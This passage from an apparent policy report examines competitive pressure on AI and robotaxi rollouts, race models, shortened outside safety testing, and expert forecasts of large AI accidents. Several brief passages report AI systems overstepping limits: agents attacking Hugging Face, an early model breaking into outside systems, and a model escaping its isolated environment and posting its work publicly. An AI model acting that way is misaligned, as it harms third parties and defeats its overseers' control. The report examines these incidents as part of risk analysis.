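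Automatic cut-offs act faster than managers can. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after requests surged, while the futures exchange stopped trading within seconds of the worst selling. A market can safely pause for five minutes, but a car that stops in a traffic lane is a danger. A fleet's cut-off should therefore refuse new trips and start sending cars to park while most of them can still move.

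China has drawn a similar conclusion from Wuhan. According to ifeng, a mandatory national standard that drafters completed in June requires a car to handle the situation on its own when communications or remote help fail. China announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles in August (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*).

Capping fleet size is the bluntest remedy and depends least on predicting the cause of a failure. After the Wuhan stoppage, China stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars or enter new cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. It has since resumed issuing them in some places, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. A regulator could also tie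 the cap to a company's tested capacity to answer requests. In the example above, 50 assistants can answer 250 requests in ten minutes, so a company with 50 assistants would be limited to 250 cars in any area where one event could affect them all.

If the cars are safer than human drivers, the cap could lead to more serious crashes. At the mileage Waymo reported in February, 1,000 of its cars drive about 70 million miles a year. Going by its crash comparison, human drivers would have about 15 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo's cars about one. Holding back 1,000 cars for a year could mean about 14 more such crashes, if people drove those miles themselves. A regulator who keeps a cap in place for years needs good reason to think it prevents something worse. A cap that rises as soon as the company passes a full-load test would lead to far fewer extra crashes,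 and it gives the company a reason to hire the extra assistants.

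## Does competition make developers skip steps?

There is good evidence that competition leads developers to shorten the steps of a rollout, and most of it comes from companies that decided for themselves when to move to the next step. Precautions can put a developer at a disadvantage. A robotaxi company that pays 50 remote assistants, when ten would do on an ordinary day, has higher costs than a rival that pays ten, and a developer that waits for test results gives its competitors time to catch up. Lawsuits, lost markets and regulators discourage developers from rushing, with mixed success.

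### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an influential model of the pressure to skip precautions. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

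A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, all at the same safety level *s*, and nobody knows how able any team is. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005, and a win is worth *s* to it. But it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and the extra 0.01 risk of disaster in that case reduces its expected gain by 0.002. Cutting safety therefore benefits the team as long as 0.005 × *s* is more than 0.002, so all five teams end up at *s* = 0.4, with a 60% chance of disaster. With only two teams, the reduction is 0.005, and neither team gains by giving up any safety. In general, *n* teams settle at *s* = µ/(*en*), or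 at *s* = 1 if µ/(*en*) is greater than 1.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than shortcuts. In that case, with more teams, the winner is more likely to be skilled enough to win without shortcuts.

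More surprisingly, knowing how far ahead or behind each team is adds to the danger. Suppose *e* = 1 and everyone can see that the best team leads the second by 0.3. If the leader chose more than 30% safety, the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions and would have nothing to lose by trying. The leader therefore chooses only 30%.

In the model, a disaster ruins everyone, including the team that caused it, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. But a developer and its rivals would probably survive an accident that kills 60 people, and most of the loss would fall on the victims. The developer therefore has less to fear from the accident itself than a team in the model does, so its caution depends more on how customers, courts and regulators would respond.

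### When rivals can watch each other

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms respond to each other. Each firm develops its technology until it stops for good, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely the further the leader goes. When the risk is high compared with the profits from going on, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when its rival stops, neither goes past a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain. They always do so if each thinks the other is too likely to never stop.

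So information made the first race more dangerous, because a firm that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. It makes this race safer because firms can find out that a rival has stopped, which gives them a reason to stop too.

A later paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the risk to their own profits is low, the firms race. At moderate risk they may race or hold back, and at high risk only restraint is stable. Restraint is also harder to sustain when a firm can build a lead in secret before deploying anything. The low-risk result is discouraging because a single accident that killed 50 people would rarely threaten a whole industry's profits.

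Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a race between three AI companies with a common limit on the computing power each may spend on research. In the main scenario, the racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The common limit extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If the companies kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance would be 54%. The 75% is an assumption from another group's worked example, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

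*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of volunteers competed in a simple race. Safe development moved a player one step forward and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people chose the unsafe option. The rival's previous choice mattered more, with the odds of an unsafe choice nearly twice as high after the rival had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons in advance, and volunteers playing for small stakes are only a rough guide to how company boards behave.

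### Uber's test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car during automated driving, and had designed its own software not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash. This left the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

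Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had two people in each test car. It then cut this to one. Uber said the change let it put more test cars on the road. It had reason to know that operators' attention lapsed, because it found 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Yet it rarely checked the video from the cameras that faced them.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed. The NTSB's chairman said that Uber "did not make safety the top priority", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The investigators did not blame competition, so the case is indirect evidence. But Uber gave up a safeguard to test more cars at once, which is the tradeoff described in the models.

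Uber had also avoided a stricter regulator. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company would not apply for a testing permit. Uber then sent the cars to Arizona, which had no process for reviewing the safety of a test before it began.

### Less time for outside testers

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, but testers had only days to evaluate its later model o3, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

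The evidence in published documents is more mixed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long outside testers had with various models. An AI model did most of the research, which miclchen spot-checked.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Length of test or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
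| o3 | April 2025 | METR | about 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Britain's AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Britain's AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These tests did not get steadily shorter, and companies' own tests may last longer. But the EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the risks it covers, and none of these tests lasted that long. Another tester, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. An early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January. More time might not have helped outsiders find this, since the evidence was in Anthropic's own records.

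By July 2026, some testers again said they had only days to test models, where they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They also ran into limits on how much they could use the models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This makes it hard for testers to insist on more time.

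### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies say in advance that they may relax their safeguards if a rival lacks them. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

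The argument that a company adds little risk by matching a competitor's weaker safeguards is reasonable for misuse. Once criminals can get a dangerous ability from one company, a second company adds little safety by withholding it. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If one company's agents sometimes damage the systems they work on, a second company that releases agents with the same flaw will cause more accidents, among its own customers.

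Outsiders also cannot determine whether a company has followed its framework. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the internal model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's criteria for "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires certain safeguards before the company can continue developing such a model.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It said it would publish regular risk reports instead.

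Gan's model supports part of this argument. In the model, when one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so the benefit is much smaller than under a common rule. But even this partial slowdown suggests that pausing alone is less futile than Anthropic's argument implies.

Anthropic has lost some trust because of the decision. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Barber, *The AI Race Has No Brake*, 2026). On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the dropped commitments,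 and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic can reply that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for the whole industry to slow down. The critics' best point is that a promise to slow down if everyone else does, does not require a company to change anything until everyone else agrees.

### What an accident costs the company

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in February 2026 that the AI race could end in a "Hindenburg-style disaster" (Sample, 2026, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, The Guardian). He said companies desperate for customers were releasing products before anyone fully understood what they could do and where they failed, and that one spectacular failure could destroy confidence in the technology. His examples included a deadly software update for self-driving cars. The 1937 Hindenburg fire killed 36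 people, fewer than this report's threshold for a large accident, but passenger airships never recovered.

Companies would have a strong reason to be careful if they believed that a large accident would damage confidence in AI. But this deterrent is weaker than it looks, because the loss of confidence would affect every developer. A company that takes a shortcut gets the whole benefit and bears only part of the harm.

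Penalties that fall on one company work better. Uber stopped all its tests on public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash. It resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car again and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Cruise lost its permits and then its funding. Other robotaxi companies surely learned something from these cases, but only after somebody had been killed or badly hurt.

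Courts can add to the cost of skipping safety steps. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner liable for not carrying a working radio, although few tugboats had one. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an AI developer to a voluntary standard that the developer had ignored.

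How much liability deters a company depends on the sums involved. Suppose skipping a test lets a company launch a month earlier but adds a 1% chance of an accident with $2 billion in damages. The expected cost is $20 million, so skipping the test is profitable if launching a month earlier is worth more than that. If victims could prove the AI's role only half the time, the expected cost would fall to $10 million. Damages beyond what the company owns do not deter it. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, in return for insurance that pays victims quickly.

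Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not only by whether they comply with the rules. AI insurance is less developed. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Insurers worry most about a single fault that produces thousands of claims at once, and staged rollouts are also worst at catching such correlated failures. Exclusions leave companies that use AI with more of the risk, which may lead them to ask developers harder questions, but insurers that exclude AI claims don't inspect developers or charge careless ones more.

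Customers can demand evidence of safety too, although they often favor less safe products. Airlines wanted a 737 MAX that needed no simulator training, and the people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o liked it. Customers are best able to push for safety when they can test a product themselves, as a large hospital can with a silent trial.

Some developers have held back models for short periods despite competition. OpenAI delayed the full GPT-2 for nine months, and Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks. It is much harder to find a leading company that gave up its competitive position for safety.

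### Agreeing to slow down

The heads of several companies say they would slow down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms from competition.

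Such an agreement would hold only if it bound every serious competitor and covered unreleased models. Each company would also need to find out quickly if another was cheating, perhaps through inspectors who measure how much computing power goes into research. September's White House accord provides for safety audits, but as Gan points out, it sets no limit on speed. A national rule would leave out foreign developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but has much more trouble doing so between countries.

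*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explores a different approach, in which developers promise to give away much of any extremely large profits they make. Winning would then bring a developer less profit, so developers would have less reason to skip steps.

American antitrust law is a further obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output or delay products, and safety is a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures. There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the government sued America's big carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

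On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will probably have to show that the companies actually agreed, since similar public statements are not normally enough. Even a weak case may make company lawyers wary of joint talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

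Companies would face much less legal risk from sharing test methods and incident reports than from agreeing on a pace. If Congress limited the pace by law, they would largely avoid that risk, because obeying a law is not conspiring with rivals. The law would also bind companies that did not want to slow down.

### Who controls the gate

Competition does the most damage when the company that pays for a delay also decides whether to delay. Uber faced much the same rivals in California and Arizona, but California took its self-driving cars off the road because it had no permit, while Arizona suspended its tests only after one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. Waymo returned to freeways within days of starting a repair in June 2026, and in November the state could stop it. Requiring outside approval gives less protection if the company does much of the checking itself, as Boeing did with the 737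 MAX.

Developers of general-purpose models mostly set their own conditions for release, including how long outsiders get to test a model. The EU's power to order a model off the market gives developers some reason to avoid an obviously careless release, but the EU can use that power only after the model is released.

Competitive pressure is probably hardest to resist before release, when a model already works inside the company and few outsiders know what it can do. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted by Axios, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI describes a long-running model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its isolated environment, found one and posted its work publicly on GitHub. In July 2026, the company paused internal access to the model after failures it had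 not expected. It did not need a regulator's approval to pause access or restore it.

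## How likely do forecasters think a large accident is?

Most experts and professional-level forecasters who have estimated the probability expect at least one AI-driven disaster by 2050 that causes dozens of deaths or very large financial damage. Their forecasts include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and estimates for malfunctions alone vary so much that they are hard to use.

### The LEAP survey

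In the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 35% among the general public, and 70% among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

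Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Combining these odds with the experts' 62% gives only a rough timetable, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other.

| Period | Chance that the first such event happens then | Average chance per year if none has happened before |
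|---|---|---|
| mid-2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 15.5% | 5% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 31% | 4% |

People will presumably use AI far more in the 2040s than they do now, so a yearly risk that hardly rises implies a much lower risk per use. Experts may forecast this because they expect testing and standards to improve. But they could make the same forecast if they expected no improvement and were unsure how dangerous AI is, because ten years without a disaster would be evidence that the risk had been low all along.

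The causes forecasters named most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, then transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Operators of power grids and waterworks still use AI mostly for warnings and forecasts, so the forecasters who named infrastructure probably assumed that AI will take over more control.

The question covers attacks as well as accidents, so the chance of a large accident must be below 62%. If accidents made up half of the expected events, for example, the chance of at least one by 2050 would be about 38%. The survey did not include a question about the share of events that would be accidents.

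Forecasters also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected warnings from smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything reached that scale. Gradual deployment relies on the same reasoning, but when it is applied to whole societies, an accident that kills 50 people could be one of the warnings.

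The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would impose a stage gate by 2030, restricting the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

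### Metaculus and the exclusion of negligence

The Metaculus question about AI malfunction has a nearer deadline, the end of 2031, and requires 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Around January 2025, its 136 forecasters put the chance at 80%, and the middle half ranged from 67% to 85%. The threshold in a companion question is 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. In late 2024, its 37 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 25%, and the middle half ranged from 8% to 60%.

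Articles from that time still quote the 25%. By October 2025 the forecast on the larger question had risen to 40%, with 41 forecasters, while the smaller one was still at 80%, with 141. Metaculus listed both figures beside an older question, dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023). Both forecasts predate the Minab strike and the discovery of the 2026 break-ins, so they don't reflect how forecasters reacted to either.

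Both malfunction questions exclude harm caused by human negligence. That condition is very restrictive, because investigators of a serious accident nearly always find that somebody was careless. For example, Uber's software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, but official investigators blamed a distracted operator and a poor safety culture. A similar accident with 100 deaths might not count. Forecasters who say 80% probably expect Metaculus to apply the condition loosely.

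Forecasters may also be thinking mainly of financial losses. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike update cost America's largest companies $5.4 billion. A comparable failure of an AI system could meet the $1 billion threshold without killing anyone.

The larger Metaculus question is stricter than LEAP's in every respect. It requires 20 times as many deaths or twice the damage, and it excludes attacks. Any event that met its conditions would also meet LEAP's, so a consistent forecaster would give the Metaculus question a lower probability. Yet Metaculus forecasters gave it 40% by the end of 2031, while LEAP's experts gave theirs about 16%. The different definitions can't explain that gap, so the two groups must disagree about AI itself.

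The two Metaculus forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If both are right, then once a malfunction has cost $1 billion or killed 100 people, there is an even chance that one will cost $200 billion or kill 1,000 before 2032. Disasters on the larger scale are normally much rarer than that. Only 41 people contributed to the 40% forecast, so it deserves little weight.

### Experts on much larger catastrophes

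*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports what 272 experts expected over the five years to 2030. They answered in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. An accident that killed one person and an accident that killed 60 would both fall in the middle level. The study's best-known results are therefore about events far deadlier than the accidents discussed here, although its financial threshold is the same as LEAP's.

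The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows some of the largest reductions.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
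| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Neither involves a single event that could count as a large accident.

These reductions show only that the experts think some precautions would help. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence, as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They deliberately left out details, so one expert may have imagined staged releases, another stricter liability, and a third better security for model weights. Several were sceptical that mitigations would reduce the risk from AI systems with conflicting goals by much, and one expected pragmatic measures to reduce it only "by a relatively small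 amount".

The 24 percentages can't be added together because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapon, and competition between developers is more a cause of other disasters than a disaster itself. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all described the same few events, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the highest single risk. The study did not ask for a combined probability and warns against inferring one from its results.

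It also reports averages, while LEAP reports medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the average is nearly 11%. This matters because the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes.

### Who answers, and how well they have done

People who are worried about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its dangers. The researchers invited 826 experts through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 20% completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the estimates, and that specialists in a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than superforecasters do.

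LEAP is less open to that objection, since its superforecasters gave a higher probability than its experts. But its forecasters disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts, across all the survey's questions, to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

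Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), a member of the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

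Faster progress should probably raise the harm forecasts, or at least bring them forward, because the forecasters think rapid progress is more dangerous. However, most of them correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. If businesses are slow to give AI important work, an accident will take longer to become possible, however capable the models are. Underestimating progress also doesn't reliably lead to underestimating harm. Superforecasters and the public made similar mistakes about progress, but one group gave a major harm event a 70% chance and the other gave it 35%.

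Forecasters have no set of past large accidents from which to calculate a rate. The experts' 62% comes to about 4% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2050, and the public's 35% comes to a little under 2%. No undisputed event of this kind has happened since ChatGPT came out four years ago. The chance of four years without one is 85% at the experts' rate and 93% at the public's, so the record does little to show which estimate is better. Smaller incidents are more common, but MIT warns that the databases recording them are a somewhat biased sample.

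Even the outcome in 2050 would be only weak evidence about whether the experts or the public forecast better, because it resolves a single question and it takes many to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. If a major event has happened by then, that will favour the experts' forecast over the public's by less than two to one.

Another way to cope with the lack of cases is to work through hypothetical ones. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could show what a given disaster would cost and who would pay, but how often to expect one would still be a matter of judgement.

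### Forecasting the effect of a precaution

All these forecasts take into account the precautions the forecasters expect. Someone who says 62% may think that safety standards are useless, or that the figure would be 90% without them. To find out which, researchers would have to ask forecasters for the probability with and without a specific precaution, such as a mandatory silent trial before AI controls a power grid.

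AI models may make such forecasts easier to obtain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. In September, the combined forecast was a 6% chance of AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050, three times the LEAP experts' figure. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A paper published with the dashboard includes preliminary forecasts for different government policies.

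According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to find out how well they do on conditional ones. Conditional forecasts are hard to check even afterwards. If governments make staged rollouts compulsory, nobody will see how many accidents would have happened without them, so only the forecast that assumed compulsory rollouts can be compared with what happened.

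Questions about small failures would give forecasters much more practice. They could predict how many robotaxi recalls will follow a failed repair, or how many incidents California's first summary will contain in January 2027. A good record on such questions would be a better reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a disaster than their confidence in it, though it would not prove that they can foresee one.
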